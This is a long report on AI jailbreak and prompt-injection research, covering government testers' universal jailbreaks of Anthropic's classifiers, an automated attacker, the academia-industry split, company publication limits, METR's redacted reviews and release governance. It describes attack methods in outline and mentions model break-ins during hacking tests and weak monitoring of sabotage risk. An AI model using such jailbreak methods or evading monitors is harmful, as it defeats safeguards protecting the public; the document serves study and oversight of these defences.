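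The testers found several universal jailbreaks. One exposed such a basic weakness that Anthropic redesigned its safeguards instead of just blocking that method. The testers also built a system that improved a weak jailbreak step by step until it became universal. They found some of the classifiers' weaknesses only after deployment.

An ordinary criminal can't see the scores or the documents, so these results don't show that criminals could easily do the same. But the weaknesses existed even without the access that helped testers find them quickly, and a spy who stole the documents would have some of the same advantages. Anthropic hasn't published how many hours the testers spent, so their success can't be compared directly with the bounty participants' record.

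### An automated attacker, and people who never enter

In October 2026 Anthropic's automated attacker met the company's goal of matching all its bounty participants combined. Anthropic had set the goal to prepare for attackers more sophisticated than its bounties could simulate, including teams working for governments.

Anthropic reports that the system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons on its biological-weapons classifiers and tied in the other. This is a demanding standard because the best entry could come from a different person each time. A year earlier, people had still beaten Nasr and colleagues' automated search, although the two studies used different attacks and defences.

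Anthropic set the test for this goal and judged the result itself. It has said it will publish a fuller account, but hasn't said how much dangerous information the system or the human participants obtained. The result is encouraging about Anthropic's ability to find weaknesses, but it also suggests that attackers could get more past the classifiers than the bounties had indicated. Anthropic can use the new attacks to train better classifiers.

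The comparison also can't show how the system would do against skilled people who never enter a bounty. Anthropic considered candidates' ethical judgement when choosing participants for its first bounty, which was sensible but tends to exclude the people the classifiers are meant to stop. Someone who plans to use a jailbreak, or sell it for more than the bounty, has little reason to report it, and a government's hackers would probably keep theirs secret.

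Anthropic says it pays outside companies to watch public forums and black markets for unreported jailbreaks. This may catch a jailbreak that people share or sell, but not one that an attacker keeps private. In its current roadmap, Anthropic promises to maintain its protections but acknowledges that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

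## Did robustness research move from universities to companies?

Many robustness researchers now work for AI companies, but university researchers still write most AI papers. The clearest shift is in the experiments, because outsiders can't fully test the defences on a company's chatbot when they can't see its classifiers, customer conversations or unreleased models.

Companies such as Google were already part of the field before 2023, so the change is one of balance.

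### Where the researchers work

In 2004, 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities took jobs in industry. By 2020 almost 70% did, according to the *Science* article that MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* introduces. Companies were hiring about eight times as many AI researchers from university faculties as in 2006.

The number of people at universities can hold steady or grow even as their share falls. In 2004, 79 of every 100 graduates did something other than join a company. If only 30% do so now, it would take about 263 graduates to produce the same 79, and AI has grown a lot since then.

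*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States by linking their publications to government employment records. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. "Industry" means any employer other than a college or business school, so the share includes staff at non-profit research institutes and people who wrote one AI paper as students and then became ordinary programmers. The figures therefore overstate how much research takes place inside companies.

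AI researchers began leaving universities at a faster rate around 2017, and the increase was mostly among young researchers who joined large, long-established firms. Pay is an obvious reason. In 2015 dollars, earnings for the top 1% of AI researchers in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, while top academic earnings rose from $301,000 to $392,000. Researchers who left universities permanently published 65% fewer papers a year on average and obtained many more patents.

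*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025) reports that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions are the most likely to move to companies, and that their research tends to be less novel and have less impact after they move.

In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) tested whether publishing itself attracts job offers. They compared people whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar people whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm within one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points. They estimate that moves to these firms reduce the number of published AI papers by about 1,000 a year.

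These studies cover AI in general, and their employment data mostly end by about 2020. They describe the job market in which safeguards teams later recruited, but can't show how many robustness researchers those teams hired. Nicholas Carlini and Javier Rando ended up at a company, while Florian Tramèr moved from a company to a university.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* comes closest to a headcount. Its estimates for 15 university groups add up to about 130 full-time equivalents, compared with 85 for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. Readers thought the company figures were too low, but the university total is also incomplete. It omits, for example, Tramèr's group in Zurich, one of the best known for attacks on AI models. It also includes people who work on interpretability and other subjects, so it can't show whether most robustness researchers work at universities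 or companies.

### Where the papers come from

Akcigit and colleagues found that industry's share of AI researchers rose by 20 percentage points, while its share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32%.

More recent data suggest the same. In *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) used a language model to sort AI preprints, papers posted online before formal publication, by their authors' employers. Of the papers the model could classify, 62% had only university authors in 2021 and 65% did in 2025. About 9% had only company authors in both years, and the share with both fell from 30% to 26%.

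The decline in collaboration may not be real. The model left more than a third of the 2025 papers unclassified, and when Maganur and Kejriwal checked 50 of these by hand, 30% turned out to be joint work. Most of the others came from universities. The finding that universities dominate is much more reliable.

Maganur and Kejriwal also compared the number of joint papers with what they would expect if authors teamed up at random. Suppose 80% of authors work at universities and 20% at companies. A random team of four would include both kinds with probability 1 − 0.8^4 − 0.2^4, or about 59%. If only 30% of four-author papers were joint, the ratio of actual to expected would be about 0.5. The actual ratio was well below 1 in all the major subfields they examined. This is a demanding standard, since people usually write papers with nearby colleagues. About a quarter of all papers were joint, which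 is still a lot.

According to *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, the yearly number of safety papers at three leading machine learning conferences rose more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2026, and adversarial robustness and red-teaming were among the largest subfields. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of nearly 50,000 papers on language model safety within two years of ChatGPT's launch.

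By contrast, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney and Guest, 2024) found only 80 relevant papers from three leading companies between January 2022 and July 2024. It used a narrower definition, so the two totals aren't directly comparable. But even if only one in fifty of the papers in the larger count were serious safety research, that would still be 1,000 papers, too many for the three companies to have written most of them.

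Companies do better than universities on influence, measured by citations. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five AI companies with six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. The universities had authors on 795 safety and reliability papers, and the companies had authors on 383. The study divided each paper's citations among its authors, so OpenAI got half the citations for a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four. Counted this way, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety and reliability work than any of the six universities.

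Citations partly reflect fame, and a paper about a chatbot that millions of people use will attract readers whatever the paper's quality. The comparison also omits every university outside the United States, including ETH Zurich. It still suggests that university researchers increasingly respond to problems and methods that companies have made prominent.

### How much of the companies' published research is about safety?

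*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, January 2026) addresses this question using 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications page. A Gemini model read each title and estimated the probabilities that the work was about safety, making models more capable, or something else. Finke counted an item as safety research if its safety probability rounded up to one, then fitted a curve for each company to see how the share of safety research had changed.

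The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. Finke's conclusion that Anthropic's reputation for safety was mostly a product of 2023 goes too far. The uncertainty ranges for the companies overlapped or nearly did, and a reader of Finke's post pointed out that the count missed much of Anthropic's safety work, which appears only on a separate alignment site.

Another reader raised the more basic problem that companies publish very little of the research that improves their main models. If a company publishes ten of its 20 safety projects and five of its 100 capability projects, safety makes up 67% of its publications but only 17% of its projects. Google DeepMind has the opposite problem, because its many publications on subjects such as biology, which have little to do with Gemini, make safety look like a smaller part of its research.

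The count is therefore a reasonable guide to what the companies choose to show the public, but weak evidence of how they divide their staff. Because it includes no universities, it can't show whether research moved from universities to companies.

### Ten well-known papers

The table lists ten influential papers on jailbreaks and prompt injection to make it easier to see who works with whom. Most of these papers or their methods have come up already, but two are new. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* uses one language model to write and improve attacks on another. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* adjusts a basic attack to suit each target.

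| Year | Paper | Authors' main affiliations | Type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* | Carnegie Mellon, Center for AI Safety, Google DeepMind, Bosch | Joint |
| 2023 | *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* | University of Pennsylvania | University |
| 2024 | *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* | EPFL, in Lausanne | University |
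| 2024 | *Many-shot Jailbreaking* | Anthropic, with researchers at Toronto, Stanford and Harvard | Joint |
| 2024 | *The Instruction Hierarchy* | OpenAI | Company |
| 2024 | *AgentDojo* | ETH Zurich and the start-up Invariant Labs | Joint |
| 2025 | *Constitutional Classifiers* | Mostly Anthropic | Company |
| 2025 | The CaMeL paper | Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich | Joint |
| 2025 | *The Attacker Moves Second* | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and others | Joint |
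| 2026 | *Constitutional Classifiers++* | Mostly Anthropic | Company |

These ten papers are an illustration, not a sample. Rando, Zhang and colleagues' *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), a version of their *Position* paper, cites the first seven, which is some evidence that other researchers consider them important. But it also cites many others, and a different choice could easily change the totals. Adding Google DeepMind's paper on defending Gemini and OpenAI's *IH-Challenge* would raise the company papers from three out of ten to five out of twelve.

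Both university papers are about attacks, and all three company papers are about defences for the company's own models. This split makes sense because a professor with a modest budget can attack a chatbot through its public interface, but only OpenAI can retrain GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank its instructions differently.

The papers also come from a fairly small group of researchers. Carlini, Tramèr or both worked on four of the ten. Carlini was at Google DeepMind for the first paper in the table and at Anthropic for *The Attacker Moves Second*, so affiliations can change while the same people do the research.

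### What outsiders can't test

A university researcher would struggle to test whether a company's classifiers stop people from getting help with biological weapons without also blocking biology students. The researcher can send jailbreaks to the public chatbot only until the company closes the account. If the chatbot refuses, it may be unclear whether a classifier stepped in or the model itself declined. The researcher also can't measure how often ordinary students get blocked without a large sample of real conversations. By the time the paper comes out, the company may have replaced both the model and the classifier.

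Company staff can switch the classifier off, run the same attack again and see what changes. They can measure false alarms on real traffic and test the next model months before its release. Anthropic's newer defence uses Claude's internal calculations, which nobody outside the company can see in the public product.

Strauss and colleagues list other records that companies keep to themselves, such as safety incident reports, fine-tuning data, and internal test results. Companies often place tight restrictions on partnerships with academics and require company approval for publication. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their collection, although filters are one of companies' main defences.

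One proposal would give different groups different levels of access to companies' records. Approved academics would see limited samples of privacy-protected records, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand what they needed. Companies would get some legal protection in return, because the records could otherwise help people sue them. This would help researchers answer questions about real traffic, but it would be less useful to those who want to change a classifier and see what happens, which requires a working copy.

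### What they can still test

Anyone with enough computing power can download an open model, look inside it, retrain it and attack it thousands of times without having an account banned. The results sometimes apply to closed systems too, as they did in the 2023 jailbreak paper by Kolter, Carlini and their colleagues.

Some important robustness questions are mainly about open models. Someone who downloads a model can train it further until it stops refusing harmful requests, so researchers have tried to build models that resist this. Rando and colleagues point out that such an attacker is much stronger than one who can only change a picture or a prompt. Academics can study this threat under realistic conditions because a real attacker would have the same files.

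Researchers can also test defences that surround a model and leave the model itself unchanged. AgentDojo provides simulated tasks for AI assistants and checks whether an injected instruction succeeded, so a university group can compare defences without reading any real person's email. Simulated tasks are simpler than real ones, though, and take a lot of work to build.

Academics don't always make good use of this openness. Chu and colleagues examined 31 benchmarks, or standard tests, for jailbreaks, prompt injection and false statements by chatbots, along with 382 other papers on the same subjects. Code was accessible for 87% of the benchmarks and 44% of the other papers, but Chu and colleagues could run only 39% of the benchmarks without modifying the code. If each group has to modify a test's code before using it, their results may not be comparable, even though no company has hidden anything.

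### Problems that a company job doesn't solve

Rando and colleagues argue that problems in adversarial machine learning have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. Much of this applies equally to people inside companies, so better access wouldn't remove all the difficulties.

Company staff can also disagree about whether an answer is harmful, and there is no natural limit on what an attacker may type. An attack can even succeed without revealing anything new, as when a chatbot repeats a dangerous passage that the user has just pasted in.

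Researchers often use another language model to judge the answers. The judge may count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, even if the answer is useless. An attack on the target model may also cause the judge to misclassify answers. A company can make the mistake of testing a defence with the same judge the defence uses to block harmful answers as easily as a university can. The defence then gets a perfect score however many attacks the judge misses, because it has already blocked every answer the judge would count as harmful.

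Research on making a model forget dangerous knowledge while keeping the rest has related problems. Researchers could once define forgetting as removing particular training examples, but knowledge of bioweapons is spread over many documents and overlaps with ordinary biology. They may get a model to stop giving this information even though it still has the knowledge.

Some people think the new problems are easier in one respect, because a chatbot should never give instructions for building explosives, whereas an image classifier has to recognise a cat in some pictures and reject it in others. Rando and colleagues reply that the same instructions can come in many forms, including answers to a series of harmless-looking questions. Others think that several imperfect layers of defence, partly kept secret, may be good enough. Rando and colleagues accept that this protects users but worry that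 it prevents rigorous testing by outsiders.

They recommend that researchers decide whether a paper is meant to expose a real danger or to improve scientific understanding. A paper that exposes a danger can be valuable even if nobody can measure the harm precisely. For papers meant to improve understanding, they suggest smaller, well-defined problems, such as jailbreaks in which the attacker may add only a short passage of fixed length. Universities are well placed for this work, which needs careful definitions and open models more than secret data. The risk is that researchers would spend another decade on a toy problem.

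At Anthropic, Rando and Carlini can now study models that outsiders can't access, but they still have to decide what counts as a harmful answer.

### Did it move, or grow in both places?

The argument that robustness research moved to companies is based on hiring and access to models. Companies hired several of the field's best-known researchers and can offer young ones far more money. They also control the systems that people most want to secure. If a university group can test only older or smaller models, its results may no longer apply by the time it publishes them. On this view, university research has become less important even though universities still publish papers steadily.

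The case that robustness research grew at both universities and companies rests mainly on publication records. The number of AI preprints more than tripled between 2021 and 2025, and universities' share didn't fall. Safety papers multiplied, and many of the best-known robustness papers have both university and company authors. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that most first authors of joint papers at two leading AI conferences came from universities, and first authors usually do most of the work. However, most of the institutions active in these collaborations were in China, so the result may not apply to OpenAI or Anthropic.

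Papers written jointly by universities and companies are consistent with either answer. A doctoral student may spend six months at a company, use its models and computers, and publish under the university's name. The paper would count as academic participation, but the student couldn't have done the experiment at the university.

Counting robustness papers by year would help show whether the field moved to companies or grew in both places. Researchers could record each author's employer at the time and divide credit for the paper among those employers, as Strauss and colleagues did. If the field moved, papers written entirely at universities should become rarer or increasingly test old models. If it grew in both places, the number of those papers should rise, and many should still report new findings about current systems. It would also help to know whether university groups replace the people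 they lose.

Chu and colleagues' collection would be a good start, because it includes 258 papers on jailbreaks and 39 on prompt injection. But they considered authors' institutions as a possible reason why some benchmarks become popular, not to see whether research moved from universities to companies. The collection also ends in November 2024 and favours well-known papers.

Growth at both universities and companies explains the publication figures so far better than a move from one to the other, though those figures mostly cover AI or safety as a whole. For tests of deployed defences, the evidence favours a move to companies. But government testers broke Anthropic's classifiers after the company gave them early versions and internal documents, and they found weaknesses that its own staff had missed. This suggests that the move is at least partly due to outsiders' lack of access.

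## What can company researchers publish?

Researchers at AI companies still publish many of their attacks and defences, but they need their employer's approval. The company also decides how much detail to release, from a full paper to a sentence in a press statement. Companies withhold findings mainly because some would help attackers and others would help competitors.

### Who approves a paper?

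When Carlini left Google DeepMind in March 2025, he wrote that its leaders didn't share two of his beliefs about publication. He thinks research on machine learning security should be open by default, because the field has a lot to learn and little time. He also thinks researchers should write papers for other scientists, without promotion or legal hedging.

Carlini had found it "considerably more difficult" to get papers approved than when he joined Google in 2018. He said he kept publishing only by forcing his way through, regardless of the rules. A famous researcher can do that at less risk than a new recruit, so his record probably overstates how freely his colleagues could publish. He praised his colleagues and immediate managers, and kept the details of his complaints private.

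A month later the Financial Times reported similar complaints from seven current and former research scientists at Google DeepMind. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) describes the new rules, which included a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals. According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, three former researchers said the company was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit or results that made its models look bad. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the company also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

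A person close to Google DeepMind told the Financial Times that the lab did not block papers on security vulnerabilities, and routinely published them after giving the affected company a chance to fix the flaw. The published record partly supports this. Google DeepMind researchers co-wrote two well-known papers on weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 the lab published evidence that its own model, Gemini 2.5, was vulnerable to prompt injection. So there was no general ban, though Google DeepMind could still have blocked a particular paper.

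The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) quotes a concern about the pace of AI progress. A biased publication record is a more serious danger for robustness. If a developer tests a filter against ten kinds of attack, the filter stops eight, and the developer publishes only those eight results, every published figure is accurate but the filter appears to have stopped every attack.

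Carlini understood Anthropic's policy to be more favourable to publishing. Anthropic considers training the best models and designing products important, but not research, so it doesn't publish how it does either. It treats safety as research and publishes it, because every developer needs to be safe and nobody yet knows how. Some of its security staff only apply known methods to products and aren't expected to publish.

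Carlini formed this impression in conversations before he started the job. Anthropic's papers on its classifiers mostly fit this impression, although they leave out some details to protect the system. The policy is harder to apply when a fact concerns both safety and competition, as Anthropic's dealings with outside evaluators later showed.

OpenAI's papers and joint projects give some idea of what it allows researchers to publish. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models, and both published the results on 27 August (Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety*, 2025). Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than Anthropic's own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable in simulated misuse (The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*). Companies can therefore publish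 a rival's weaknesses without starting a feud, at least when both have agreed to the tests.

Some restrictions continue after a researcher leaves a company. A non-disparagement agreement, which limits what someone may say against the company, may still apply to a researcher who left to speak freely. The Future of Life Institute criticised Meta in 2026 for enforcing such an agreement.

### What happens to a finding

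The table gives a documented case of each main outcome.

| What the company does | Case | What outsiders can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publishes the finding in full | *The Attacker Moves Second*, on twelve defences | The methods and results, by repeating the attacks |
| Publishes it after a disclosure period | The 2023 paper on extracting ChatGPT's training data | The method, though OpenAI may have changed the product |
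| Summarises it in a system card | METR's tests of GPT-5 | The main results, but not all the evidence |
| Shows it only to governments or auditors | Much of what Anthropic showed METR in 2026 | The auditor's conclusions and reputation |
| Keeps it internal | The reported Google DeepMind research on OpenAI's models | Almost nothing, unless an employee talks |

A disclosure period gives a product's maker time to fix a flaw before researchers describe it publicly. Security researchers commonly allow 90 days. Carlini, Milad Nasr and other researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities found that ChatGPT could be made to repeat passages from its training data, and recovered several megabytes for about $200. They told OpenAI on 30 August 2023 and published their paper, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, on 28 November, 90 days later.

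The 2024 paper *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* showed that outsiders could recover some hidden details of commercial models, including part of two older OpenAI models for under $20. OpenAI and Google changed their services in response. The researchers also worked out one measure of GPT-3.5 Turbo's internal size but left out the number at OpenAI's request, and readers could still judge the rest of the work without it.

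This arrangement suits a flaw that a company can fix. Prompt injection has no complete fix, so a published attack might still work after 90 days, perhaps on other companies' products too. Developers also can't recall models that people have already downloaded. A fixed period therefore gives defenders some warning but can't guarantee that publication is safe.

System cards usually contain less information than papers. The GPT-5 system card has a section on METR's tests, and METR published a longer report of its own. Even that report omitted some material. Sato, answering a reader on METR's behalf, listed the omissions as details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report to OpenAI, and said that none of them affected METR's conclusions. An outsider would still need the longer extracts to reach an independent view of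 what the model was doing.

Findings that companies don't publish are the hardest to document. Companies sometimes have a good reason to withhold them. For example, Anthropic leaves some hacking tests unpublished so that models can't learn the answers.

### From conferences to company websites

Other specialists review papers submitted to a conference, and they may ask for a stronger attack or a missing comparison before they accept one. This usually takes months. A company can post the same result on its website within days, and it can release a system card at the same time as the model. Speed matters when a developer replaces its best model several times a year, because even a careful study of a withdrawn model helps few users.

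But the company also decides when to publish, and sometimes it releases a product before the usual safety report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without one. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the report was "forthcoming", but a week later it had still not appeared. OpenAI had published the system card for Deep Research weeks after launching the product. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). A late system card matters more than a late conference paper because customers are using the model before they can read how its developer tested it.

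Losing peer review matters less than it might seem. Several of the twelve defences that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke had passed review at leading conferences, where reviewers had not asked for tests against strong enough attacks. Other people found those mistakes because they could run the defences themselves.

Losing replication is therefore more serious. A company post may report a result on an unreleased model, using prompts that nobody else can see. For example, OpenAI tested Astra on its own collection of hacking jailbreaks. Other researchers can't rerun that test or check whether the collection omits an important kind of attack.

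Competitors also lose out when companies publish too little detail. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers at AI companies read each other's papers, system cards and risk reports to learn about practical problems such as monitoring. These documents rarely contain enough detail to be as useful as they could be. Private exchanges between competitors are socially and legally difficult, so public documents are their main way to learn from each other. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

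### The terms for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can see more than the public in return for giving the company some control over what they publish. Of these evaluators, METR has published the most about its terms. According to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, it takes no payment for this work, though companies have given it free use of their models. Of the 15 evaluation reports METR lists from March 2023 to September 2026, 12 involved the developer. The other three covered Chinese models, and METR wrote them without inside information and didn't need permission to publish them.

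| METR's work on Anthropic in 2026 | Anthropic's rights | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October review of the case that misalignment risk was low | To veto the review or redact any part | No redactions, and minor changes after Anthropic's comments |
| November assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | To redact any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |
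| November review of the risk report's section on automated research | To redact any non-public information | METR described every redaction important to its conclusions |

Even an unused veto gives a company considerable power, because an evaluator may soften a criticism to avoid losing the whole review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review. Under the November terms, METR also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on it, so readers could at least learn that important evidence was missing.

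Earlier in the year METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says it notes every case where a company removed information important to the report's conclusions. The terms let a company leave the exercise without public notice, and METR set itself a high bar for contesting redactions. These concessions probably made it easier to recruit four competitors, but they also mean the participants may not be typical.

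Evaluators also have to keep secrets. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. A company is more likely to show its problems to an evaluator that doesn't leak, but this secrecy also limits who inside METR can challenge a colleague's judgement.

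In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic promises that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, and says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess. It also says it can't publish everything itself because some information could help malicious people and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive.

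The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in its 2026 index, partly because the company works with outside testers in various ways. But the institute found that the leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits. An evaluator that needs the company's consent to publish is less independent than one that doesn't, even if its access is good.

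### METR's reviews of Anthropic in 2026

METR has published criticism of Anthropic's risk reporting. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR had also reviewed an unredacted report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' or developers' work. Anthropic then sent METR a revised version, and METR (2026) published reviews of both, with an account of the differences. Such reviews serve part of the purpose of peer review, although the reviewer works under the company's terms.

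In the October review, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. But examples withheld from the public report made METR think that Anthropic's monitoring, one of the company's main protections, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could publish this conclusion freely, but it couldn't publish most of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard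 to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were uncertain how to put it together. Readers therefore had more reason than usual to want the evidence itself. A trustworthy summary might have been enough if the evidence had pointed clearly one way.

Two versions of one Anthropic document also show why the details matter, because the public statement was defensible but sounded more confident than the private one. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators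 and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The public could not easily tell from Anthropic's published report whether they had.

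Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full assessment on 27 November. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White (2026) accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

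A confidential copy would satisfy Anthropic's stated objection to publication, though each extra reader makes a leak a little more likely. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar suggestion for Congress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get a report at all.

Outside review can also help a company find its own mistakes, whether or not the reviewer publishes anything. In July, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins that it had found by searching about 141,000 records of hacking tests. While preparing records for METR in August, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident there. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million records and found no others of similar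 severity.

### The withheld cryptography results

In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks on cryptography that its researchers had discovered using Claude. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The other targeted a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them put nobody's data at risk.

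On 5 December, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

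An ordinary disclosure period would not suit these weaknesses. They are in the mathematics, so no software patch can remove them, and everyone who relies on the affected algorithms has to switch to others. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Many organisations with older equipment and smaller budgets will presumably take longer.

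The companies say the weaknesses aren't an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rest on different mathematics. Outside cryptographers can't check either claim against the findings. A researcher with a complete attack can sometimes prove it works without revealing it, by recovering a secret key someone else created. But many weaknesses only reduce the enormous amount of work an attack would take, and then experts have to check the argument.

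The methods may not stay secret for long. If two companies can find such weaknesses separately, a third might too, and according to the statement, American laboratories aren't the only ones doing this research. The announcement gives defenders a reason to hurry, but attackers can also infer from it that there is something to find. Withholding the methods gives everyone more time to switch, so the companies' decision looks reasonable for now.

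### Hiding from attackers and hiding from competitors

The security case for withholding details is strongest for a working jailbreak, because someone with no skill can copy and paste it. Researchers who find one can usually withhold the exact wording and still report the kind of weakness, the test conditions and how often the attack succeeded, which gives other researchers something to criticise. Withholding these findings too would protect the company's reputation more than its users.

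A developer that quietly fixes a jailbreak in its own model can also leave other companies' users exposed. Kolter, Carlini and their colleagues showed in 2023 that the same jailbreak can work on several companies' chatbots. Warning rivals first and publishing later would protect more people, and the 2023 and 2024 extraction papers show that companies and academics can do this.

Competition is a weaker reason for secrecy, though not always a selfish one. Someone who fears a race to build dangerous AI may not want Anthropic to publish methods that would speed up every developer. But the same argument applies to almost any evidence of how fast a company is moving, including evidence the public would need to decide whether the company should slow down. Carlini's distinction between safety research and product secrets can't settle such cases, because the same measurements are both.

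Cotra argues that published evidence also lets outsiders check the evaluators' work. If METR could only announce that a risk was low, nobody could tell whether it had done careful work or was doing a favour for a friendly company. Cotra accepts that full openness is impossible and notes that METR's report on the Hugging Face incident described its methods but left out its prompts and code.

Companies could reduce the drawbacks of secrecy without publishing everything at once. Details of a training run lose much of their value to competitors within a year or two, so a company could agree to release redacted evidence after a fixed time. It could also let a second evaluator read what METR read. If the two evaluators interpreted the evidence differently, the public would learn of an important disagreement while the evidence stayed confidential.

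## Can these teams delay or stop a release?

Safety staff at the leading AI companies can delay a release, but usually only by persuading an executive. Test results have changed or delayed several releases since 2025, with most delays lasting days or weeks. No team is publicly known to have permanently stopped the release of a model that its company's leaders wanted to release.

### Who makes the decision?

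At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the tests and safeguards for each important new model. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend release, ask for more testing or call for stronger safeguards. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk.

The group has little independence. OpenAI's leadership appoints its chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. Leaders can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The framework asks the group to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

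The board's Safety and Security Committee, which Zico Kolter chairs, has more formal power. According to Delaware News (2025), it can require more safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee belongs to OpenAI's non-profit parent, and its chair can't sit on the board of the company that runs the business. But the committee gets much of its information from the executives it oversees, so it may not hear about disagreements among staff.

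OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, forbids releasing a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. California requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so an executive who released a model despite a finding that its risk was too high might break the law. But the same executives have the final say on how much risk is acceptable.

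Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy provides for a Responsible Scaling Officer, who under the 2024 and 2025 versions made the final decision about a release jointly with the chief executive. In 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute credited the company for having the officer and for arranging outside checks on whether it follows its procedures. These arrangements make someone answerable for the decision, but they don't give the Frontier Red Team or Safeguards a veto.

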